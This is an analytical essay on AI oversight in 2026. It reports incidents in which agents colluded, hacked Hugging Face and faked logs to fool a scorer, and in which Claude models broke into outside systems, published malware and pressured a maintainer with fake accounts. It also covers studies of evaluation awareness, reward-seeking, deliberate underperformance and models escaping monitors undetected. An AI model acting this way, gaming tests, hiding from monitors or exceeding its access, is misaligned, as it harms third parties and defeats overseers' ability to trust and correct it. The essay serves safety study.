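| Oversight red-teaming | The share of sabotage attempts that its checks catch when it tells a model to sabotage research in a test | The test may be unrealistic |
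| Oversight retrospectives | The share of AI work that turns out to be faulty, grouped by how closely someone checked it | Companies learn about faults late, and tracking them takes a lot of effort |
| Researchers' time | How much time people spend checking work | Tracking software can invade privacy |
| High-stakes decisions | How AI contributes to decisions such as whether to start a training run or release a model | The answers come from staff surveys |
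| Subversion incidents | How often AI systems try to sabotage real research or hide misbehaviour, and how seriously | The company can count only the attempts it detects |
| Permission lists | What AI systems may do with and without human approval | Permissions differ between teams and keep changing |

The first two could help a company find out which row of the reviewer example applies to it. If AI reviewers catch few of the faults that a similar model plants, or if work checked only by AI turns out to be faulty much more often than work people have checked, the reviewers probably share some of the author's blind spots.

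In September, Anthropic published a measure of how well it oversees its agents and said it would give outside evaluators access similar to that of its internal risk teams. But Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI measures whether staff understand the work or has said what result would make it stop.

One proposal is for auditors to choose important pieces of research and, at short notice, ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If those people can't, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until they can. A widespread problem would take few audits to reveal. If staff don't understand a quarter of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one example. If that share is 5%, the same chance takes 90 audits. Nobody has tried the method at a leading AI company, and it would be much less useful for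 finding one deliberately hidden fault.

### What competition makes worse

The patient company with no rivals, which spent fifteen years on one model, would face most of these problems if it automated its research. Its models would produce more than people could read, and its engineers would get out of practice. It would probably use AI reviewers because they are cheap, and have its current models build new ones because they are good at it.

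Competition makes it riskier for a company to slow down so that people can keep checking its models' work. A company that isn't in a race could limit its models to 100 changes a week, or have its engineers do some of the work by hand to stay in practice, and lose only time. A company in a race could lose its lead by doing the same, and a reviewer who holds up a release may face pressure to approve it. Bodkin and colleagues warn that competition could also lead companies to weaken audits after introducing them.

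Secrecy depends more directly on rivalry. Anthropic, for example, redacted METR's assessment to avoid speeding up other developers. Without competitors, it would have much less reason to redact, though it might still withhold details that could help criminals or hostile governments.

Competition can improve oversight too. Bodkin and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and argue that companies are also under competitive pressure to improve safety. That pressure works best on measures that customers and governments can see, and gives a company less reason to spend an extra week reading code that no outsider will examine.

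### The case for automating safety research

If AI can speed up the research that makes models more capable, it might also speed up the research that makes them safe. OpenAI gives this as one reason for building an automated researcher. AI could help develop better monitoring tools and study alignment, a field with far more promising ideas than people to test them.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested this idea in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where Claude agents beat two researchers at getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The team designed the experiment to imitate a future in which people must train AI systems more capable than themselves. If researchers found a general solution, people could train such systems without being able to judge all of their work.

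The researchers used two small language models, one with about eight times as many parameters as the other. The weaker model judged which of two chatbot answers was better, and made many mistakes. The stronger model had to learn from those judgements without copying the mistakes. Scores were the percentage of the gap closed between the weaker model's accuracy and the stronger model's best accuracy. The researchers scored 23% and the agents 97%. If the weaker model's accuracy were 60% and the stronger model's best were 80%, the researchers would have reached 64.6% accuracy and the agents 79.4%.

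The researchers had adjusted four existing methods. The nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents came up with their own ideas and shared their findings on a forum. People gave each agent a different broad direction to explore. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and did worse.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, though another of their methods failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspected they had applied the method incorrectly and had not yet tried several alternatives.

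The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. The researchers had hidden the correct answers, but an agent could change its answer to one question, submit everything again, and see whether the score went up. In the coding test, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones.

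But people could still check the research. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them. This is the strongest evidence here that automation can help oversight, because a few people could supervise much more safety research than they could do themselves.

A follow-up in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), had agents look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. It found that the best methods significantly reduced the misbehaviour on public tests and largely preserved the models' general abilities.

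### Whether safety is as easy to score

Both experiments gave the agents a score to improve. Much of the work of making AI more capable also has a reliable score, such as how fast a model trains or how many mathematics problems it solves. So does some safety work, such as finding ways to break into a computer system. But Chan and colleagues point out that safety may be harder to measure than capability, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has this problem when it trains Agent-3 to be honest.

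The researchers scored the weak-to-strong experiment against an answer key. People supervising a model more capable than themselves often won't have one. Wen and colleagues also expect agents rewarded only for results to produce ideas that are hard to verify, and suggest training them to explain their work clearly. A misaligned agent could also do poor safety research on purpose, as Agent-4 does in AI 2027, and this would be easiest in areas where nobody can score the work.

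Safety research could fall far behind even if the share of work that people can score is only modestly smaller than in capability research. Suppose AI instantly does all the work that has a reliable score, which makes up 90% of capability research and 60% of safety research, and people do the rest at their usual speed. Capability research becomes ten times as fast and safety research only 2.5 times as fast. For safety research to keep up, the company would need four times as many people on the safety work that AI can't do, assuming that four times as many people get four times as much done.

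It could find some of them among the capability researchers whose work AI had taken over. Wen and colleagues similarly hope that AI will do the well-defined safety work so that people can concentrate on the vaguer problems. But a company in a race could instead have those researchers look for the next capability improvement. OpenAI says it cannot assume that progress in safety will keep pace.

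## 2025 to 2026: whether misalignment would be noticed

A company whose safety research falls behind can still avoid disaster if its models' behavior reveals that they are misaligned. In AI 2027, OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 may be misaligned while people can still switch it off, and the scenario's two endings differ in how people respond.

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' story, signs of misalignment build up gradually. Agent-1 flatters researchers and, in a few staged demonstrations, hides evidence of failure. Agent-3 sometimes uses statistical tricks to make dull results look exciting. OpenBrain patches each problem as it appears, but nobody can tell whether a patch has removed the cause or only the symptom.

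Agent-4 is the first model to work against its makers, and each piece of evidence against it has an innocent explanation. Trivial changes sometimes improve a model's results for no known reason, so its better performance under random noise could be a quirk. A model that does alignment research sometimes has to think about deception, which could explain what the probes detect. The safety team is worried because all the evidence suggests misalignment.

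In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues called it "very plausible" that nobody would catch Agent-4's scheming. Agent-4 is better than any person at AI research, a real company might put less effort into looking, and Agent-4 might need very little sabotage to get the successor it wants. So even the race ending is fairly optimistic about detection.

### How the scenario could be wrong

One objection is that serious misalignment would show much earlier and more often than in the story, giving people time to correct it. Models get better at deception gradually, so weaker ones would try it and fail first. Companies also run many copies of a model. If each of 1,000 copies had a one-in-1,000 chance per day of an obvious slip, the chance of at least one slip would be 63% on the first day and 99.9% within a week.

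The opposite objection is that a capable model would hide its aims better than Agent-4 does. The calculation about slips assumes that copies slip independently, but copies of one model may all be cautious in the same situations. Agent-4 also gets caught partly because it sabotages research before it has to. A model that did honest, excellent work until people trusted it completely would leave no evidence of its aims.

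A third view is that coherent hostile aims are unlikely to arise. Training rewards success at thousands of tasks, which could produce a jumble of habits instead of a plan. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept much of this. Their Agent-4 has a "confusing mess" of drives, and its individual copies don't mind being shut down. They argue that the copies could still seek power collectively, much as a bureaucracy protects its budget because money helps with everything it does. If that argument is wrong, there may be no conspiracy to detect, though a reckless model could still do a lot of damage.

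These views lead to different predictions. If misalignment shows early, people should see many failures and be able to find and fix their causes. If models are learning to hide it, visible failures should become rarer while the underlying problem remains. If hostile aims don't arise, failures should stay within the tasks people set.

These predictions are easier to test if we separate noticing bad behaviour from establishing its cause. Suppose a model reports that a failed experiment succeeded. A colleague can notice this by rerunning the experiment, but may still not know whether the model made a mistake, learned that good news earns a higher score, or deliberately sabotaged the work. Depending on the cause, the remedy could be to improve a tool, change the scoring rule, or stop using the model. Someone must then convince the people in charge to adopt that remedy. OpenBrain's safety team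 noticed Agent-4's behaviour but couldn't prove what caused it, so it failed to convince six of the ten committee members.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each exercise asks an agent to break into a program through one particular weakness. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, which means many agents had an impossible task.

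OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The attack continued until July 13, when Hugging Face cut off their access.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened, and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They inferred from about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Stealing the answers seemed to matter less, since many agents were already confident that their task had no proper solution.

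The agents expected the scorer to check whether they had used the intended weakness, so hundreds of them broke into another company's systems to get around that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include one, and the agents had already found answers that it would have accepted.

Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was wrong and outside their task. They joined because it might help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Some risked failing their own exercises to get information for the others. Hundreds of agents organised a large project that no person had asked for, which is evidence against the view that AI systems are too incoherent to conspire. But the project's purpose was petty, and METR reported no sign that the agents wanted anything beyond passing the test.

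The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. METR found false entries in about 7% of the records, all of them small experiments. In the cases it saw, the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, not people. The agents made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, so their intentions were unusually easy to read.

There were warning signs before this. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. The Decoder also reports that an earlier review had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and that in some of these the agents tried to hide what they had done. So far, bad behaviour has been frequent and visible, as the first objection predicts.

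Finding the cause was harder, because OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded the questions of how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from one another, but the investigators couldn't pursue this.

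The investigators also had far too much material to read. They gave most of it to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that about 5% of the agents in the incident had also run on. The agents helping the investigators wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that took the investigators some time to spot. They often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying, and one failed to make clear that an action had been malicious and deceptive. METR did not catch any of them lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

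Ordinary testing also depends partly on the models being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a guide from the think tank IAPS, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the systems that companies used to evaluate them.

In response to the incident, OpenAI did stop using the model responsible for about 95% of the agents. That is more than OpenBrain's committee does in the race ending, but the decision was much easier. The break-in at another company was more than circumstantial evidence, and the model was a research system OpenAI had not planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol remained in use. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

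### Four break-ins at Anthropic

OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three other organisations. Anthropic found a fourth case in August. All four happened during hacking exercises from the same supplier. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access.

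The fourth break-in happened in January, and nobody at Anthropic noticed it for seven months. The first search, of about 141,000 records, missed it. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found no other case as serious. The behaviour was not subtle, but there were too many records for anyone to read, and Anthropic found it only after it had a reason to look.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library of programs. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that it believed it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this claim and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment.

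In September, Anthropic changed its mind in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the exercise and changed the evidence it saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the targets were real, the model admitted more often that it might cause harm, but it behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed pieces of the original evidence to copies of Mythos 5 that had not been working on the exercise, and those copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

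Anthropic now thinks that the model was reasoning towards whatever conclusion let it continue, and that it was reckless about the consequences. It also regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. This matters beyond the four incidents because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to find out why it did something.

The other models that Anthropic studied closely did similar things for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped once it realised its target was real, although it usually carried on when researchers reran the same situation. A company that looked only at the break-ins might have applied the same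 remedy to all three models.

Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause, but it found that newer models showed less of it and that additional alignment training reduced it. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no hidden goals, no coordination between copies and no attempt to conceal anything from the company. This fits the view that today's failures come from models trying too hard at a task.

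But Anthropic's tests before release had shown no sign of misalignment this severe. Anthropic also checked whether its newer monitoring systems would have caught the incidents. The systems that block dangerous actions did so reliably. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning for signs of sabotage and extreme recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led the monitor, too, to treat the targets as simulated.

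Mythos 5 had also misbehaved at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that in July the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted. Anthropic's statement that Claude had concealed nothing did not cover this incident, in which the model tried to deceive the maintainer.

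Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model writes that it thinks everything is simulated.

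Sam (2026), in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, notes that some people interpret the summer's incidents less alarmingly, as signs of slapdash security and testing. Anthropic itself believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four. But poor security explains only how the models reached real systems, not why Mythos 5 dismissed so much evidence that the systems were real.

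### Better behaviour or better test-taking

Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 exercise as a true simulation and tested newer models on it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why newer models behave better. Their training may have improved, or they may be recognising the test.

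This second possibility is called evaluation awareness. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the institute's findings from testing models before release. In 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, could undermine the value of test results. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, that an aligned model always passes a certain test, and that a misaligned one always passes if it recognises the test but only 20% of the time if it doesn't. If models never recognise the test, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 2%. If they recognise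 it 96% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 9.7%.

Repeated testing could solve this problem, but only if the model's failures to recognise tests are random. In the same example, a misaligned model would fail at least one of 100 independent tests about 96% of the time, because it would not recognise about four of them as tests. If it always recognised the tests that mattered, none of the 100 would reveal its misalignment.

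The 96% figure probably overstates the problem, since a model can wonder whether it is in a test and then behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic's stricter measure looks inside the model for signs that it is treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a significant choice. By this measure, evaluation awareness appeared in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit records, compared with between 32% and 36% for three slightly older models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic said little about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

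A small experiment suggests that models can behave much better when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without a line explaining that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2, the public counterpart of Mythos 5.2, from 34% to 7%, but hardly changed cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). peralice calls the result very tentative, because the work took a couple of days and this comparison used only one task. But it is the most worrying pattern, since Fable 5.2 looked better than its predecessor in both versions and looked best when it knew that its behaviour was being measured.

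### Why a model might behave well only for the grader

A model can behave this way without a secret plan. It can earn high scores in training either by doing what its developers want or by working out what the grader, the procedure that scores it, will reward. The two strategies can look identical during training, like getting the coin and going to the coin's usual place in the video game.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to separate them. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other on documents that reversed these preferences. They used training rather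 than just putting this information in the instructions because a model might have disbelieved the instructions or recognised a test.

Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
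|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version looks like the more honest model when it thinks the grader values honesty, but it is far less honest when it doesn't. A company whose graders rewarded honesty would see only the 9%. The same trend appeared, on average, across 14 coding tests involving trivial preferences, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers and didn't mention the grader, the results changed much less during training.

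This makes ordinary corrections less reassuring, because a model penalised for a dishonest answer may learn only that this grader checks for honesty, as OpenBrain fears with Agent-3. There are also hints that real models consider who might be checking. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

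The result may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect. This was a short project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, presents a mathematical framework for measuring what makes a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

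Suppose a company has enough computing power for 1,000 rounds of training, divided evenly among different kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn rewards in 100 rounds if there are 10 kinds, but in only 10 rounds if there are 100. Working out what the grader scores highly could earn rewards in all 1,000 rounds either way, so variety gives it an advantage over narrow tricks. Real skill and a real wish to help would have the same advantage, however, so varied training won't necessarily produce reward-seekers.

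None of this demonstrates hostile aims. A reward-seeking model resembles Agent-3, which tries to look good to OpenBrain, much more than Agent-4, which plots against it. But Højmark and colleagues point out that their method can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. The two would behave differently only once approval stopped being useful, so developers might discover the other goal too late.

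### Whether people will still see it

People know what they do about the incidents of 2026 largely because current models wrote down what they were doing and their misbehaviour took many conspicuous steps, but both of these features may be temporary.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts to predict that AI systems would become harder to oversee unless someone intervened. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than expected.

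One of these is models' need to reason in writing, which was the basis for METR's confidence in monitoring earlier in the year. UK AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. 凤凰网 reports that the hardest problem solved by previous models would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved one that would take about 40 minutes. Models still can't do days of research this way, but they can do much more thinking than before without writing it down. Newer models are also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when testers tell them to, though they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words.

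UK AISI also had models try to escape a simulated enclosure while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest enclosure, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped undetected 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Overall, it escaped undetected in about one run in six. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions.

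These results support the second objection to AI 2027 more than the summer's incidents did. But they measure what models can hide, usually when testers ask them to, and don't establish that any model is hiding a hostile aim. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when bad behaviour is hard to disguise or takes a lot of reasoning. It sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

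Doing slightly worse safety research, as Agent-4 does, is much easier to hide than breaking into a company. In an earlier test, UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. This is the most direct evidence against a model like Agent-4 existing at the time. But the institute tested only a limited number of situations and couldn't rule out that the models behaved well because they knew they were being tested.

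## Autumn 2026: whether competing companies slow down

Noticing misalignment helps only if the company is then willing to stop, or at least wait. In AI 2027, the committee keeps using Agent-4 because China is close behind. By autumn 2026, there was some evidence about whether competition affects real companies the same way.

### Whether rivalry causes automation

A company with no competitors would probably automate its research too. AIs can do research through the night, and a useful discovery is worth having sooner even if no one else is looking for it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives a reason for urgency that doesn't depend on competition. His father died of a disease for which a cure came only a few years later.

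Competition makes waiting more expensive. Suppose automated research is worth $1 billion a month to a company, and its engineers want one more month to check the models. Without a rival, the delay costs $1 billion. If a rival is close behind, the delay also carries a 20% risk of losing customers worth $20 billion, which raises the expected cost to $5 billion. The company might accept a $1 billion cost but not a $5 billion one, even though its reasons for automating are the same in both cases.

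Anthropic's change of policy is good evidence that companies think this way. It used to promise to stop training models that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain they would be safe. Semafor reports that Anthropic dropped this pledge, and that one executive saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Blaming competitors is also a convenient excuse for a company that wants to go faster anyway. But when Anthropic published its figures on automation, oversight and computing power in September, it said it would expect them to change if companies coordinated their pace.

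The hand-over therefore looks possible without rivalry between companies. Rivalry makes it faster and harder to interrupt, and makes companies more secretive, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed.

### What a lead buys

A company that is ahead of its rivals can spend its lead on safety without falling behind. If it is four months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for three, it is still one month ahead. Working at half speed for six months would use up the same three months of its lead. A company with a lead of only one month could do neither without falling behind.

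This assumes that the rival keeps working at its present speed. If the rival's own AI doubles that speed, it will close the four-month gap in two months, and a leader that paused for three would fall behind. Stealing the leader's model also helps a rival catch up sooner, which is why the theft of Agent-2 matters so much in AI 2027.

In the scenario, OpenBrain's American rivals start three to nine months behind, and China is about six months behind in mid-2026. The real gap between American companies seems to be near the low end of that range. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing in November that they are "rarely more than a few months apart". His estimate is loose, and he gave it while explaining how much a delay had hurt his company. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's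 view as being that America has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions.

With gaps this small, a company that slows down alone has to worry about its American competitors before it worries about China. OpenBrain avoids this problem in the slowdown ending only because the president shuts down its five closest American rivals.

### A threshold for acceleration

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. The version of July 8 has a threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic can cross in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or AI could cause a "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

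- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.
- Automated research is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or chips.
- If the trend continues, progress will probably accelerate further.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in a year would be 81-fold.

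Anthropic narrowed the definition in July. If AI only keeps progress from slowing down, the company has not crossed the threshold, however much it depends on AI. Anthropic wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself, whereas a steady trend may simply continue. It admits that this has been difficult to define.

Anthropic does not have to pause when it crosses the threshold. It has to pursue ambitious security projects, collect logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems, assess its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says Anthropic will do this work whatever its competitors do. But the detailed goals are in a separate roadmap, and Anthropic calls them public goals rather than hard commitments. In an update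 on the roadmap, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive.

The policy also recommends a much stricter standard for the whole industry. A developer past the threshold should be able to argue convincingly that its models have no dangerous goals, and that even its own chief executive could not misuse them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic warns that by then AI systems may be producing much of the evidence for these arguments and could manipulate it. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone, and whether it will delay its work depends on its competitors.

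| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a model past the threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay as needed until it is at least as careful as they are |
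| A competitor adopts a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

The policy doesn't list the last row, but that row follows from the others and describes the race that worries people most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in situations it hasn't listed. It also argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be true, but it means Anthropic's firmest promise to wait applies when it has the least to lose by waiting. If American companies are only a few months apart, the first row will rarely apply.

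### Crossing it

In August, Anthropic thought AI had not yet doubled the company's pace. METR later found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

In early November, a document for Anthropic's stock market listing said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra compared the policy with METR's findings and concluded that the company had already met it. On November 9, Anthropic published a safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 which said that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic amended the listing document to say that the company had met the threshold, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected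 from future models, rather than on what it had seen in current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is going.

The threshold worked as a warning. Anthropic defined it in advance, let outsiders see the private evidence, and told investors within days of the outsiders' report that the company had met the threshold. But the policy didn't require anyone to stop when that happened, so any delay required a separate decision by the company's leaders.

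### The calls to slow down

Amodei had asked for a slowdown two months earlier. His reasons, given in a September essay, were that AI's growing ability to build its successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

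Amodei thought the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because nobody had a good plan for the extra time. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can misbehave in ways worth studying. He believes that one or two extra years of alignment work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

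His plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes it possible to verify a slowdown but doesn't cause one.

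*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as believing that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies adopted shared safety standards.

The companies making these statements may be preparing to hold back, or they may have found a way to sound responsible while carrying on. We can't tell which from the statements alone, because in a prisoner's dilemma, a player who sincerely wants everyone to slow down will talk just like one who never intends to slow down. It would be better evidence if a company gave something up without waiting for its rivals.

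### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic has slowed down at least once. Lotz reports that it delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. If the company's lead was three months, six weeks would be nearly half of it. The delay may set Anthropic back by less than its full length, because researchers can keep looking for better algorithms and improving existing models while they wait. Outsiders also have to rely mostly on Amodei's account of when the training would otherwise have begun.

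Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Research can continue with the previous model during the wait, so a new model that makes research 20% faster would be delayed in use by two weeks but set progress back by less than three days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the wait would set progress back by a week.

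The rule could matter more later. A 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and Ord's proof rules out infinite growth when there is a minimum generation time of this kind. The rule also applies only to capabilities research, so Anthropic's safety researchers could have each new model two weeks before everyone else. But Anthropic decides which models count as advancing the frontier, and no other company has to follow the rule. Amodei calls it a small first step towards a speed limit.

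The delays are also small compared with the acceleration. A company that stopped all research for six weeks of the year and worked at double speed for the other 46 would still make 92 weeks of progress at the old rate. Anthropic has shown that a company in a close race can choose to give up several weeks before an accident forces it to. That is better than the simplest form of the race argument would predict, but far short of the year or two that Amodei says would make a large difference.

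### Staying at the frontier or leaving it

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that Anthropic should keep building more powerful models even if it thinks AI is advancing too fast, because authoritarian states might otherwise build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build it safely.

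Amodei also thinks that a careful company can improve the others, in what he calls a "race to the top". They can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and they have to compete with it for staff. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

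Amodei concedes that setting an example works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off. He argues that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that its safety standards are still woefully inadequate. Amodei accepts that a company can set an example from second place, so it could have much of the good influence without leading.

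Invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose three companies are equally likely to build superintelligence first, and each would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If a more careful fourth company joins them as an equal, with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the overall risk falls to 17.5%. If the other three also copy its methods and cut their risk to 16%, the overall risk falls to 14.5%. But if they hurry because of the new competitor and their risk rises to 24%, the overall risk is 20.5%, slightly higher than it would have been without the fourth company. Anthropic's recruits are evidence that it has some good influence, but they don't show how much faster its rivals are going because of it.

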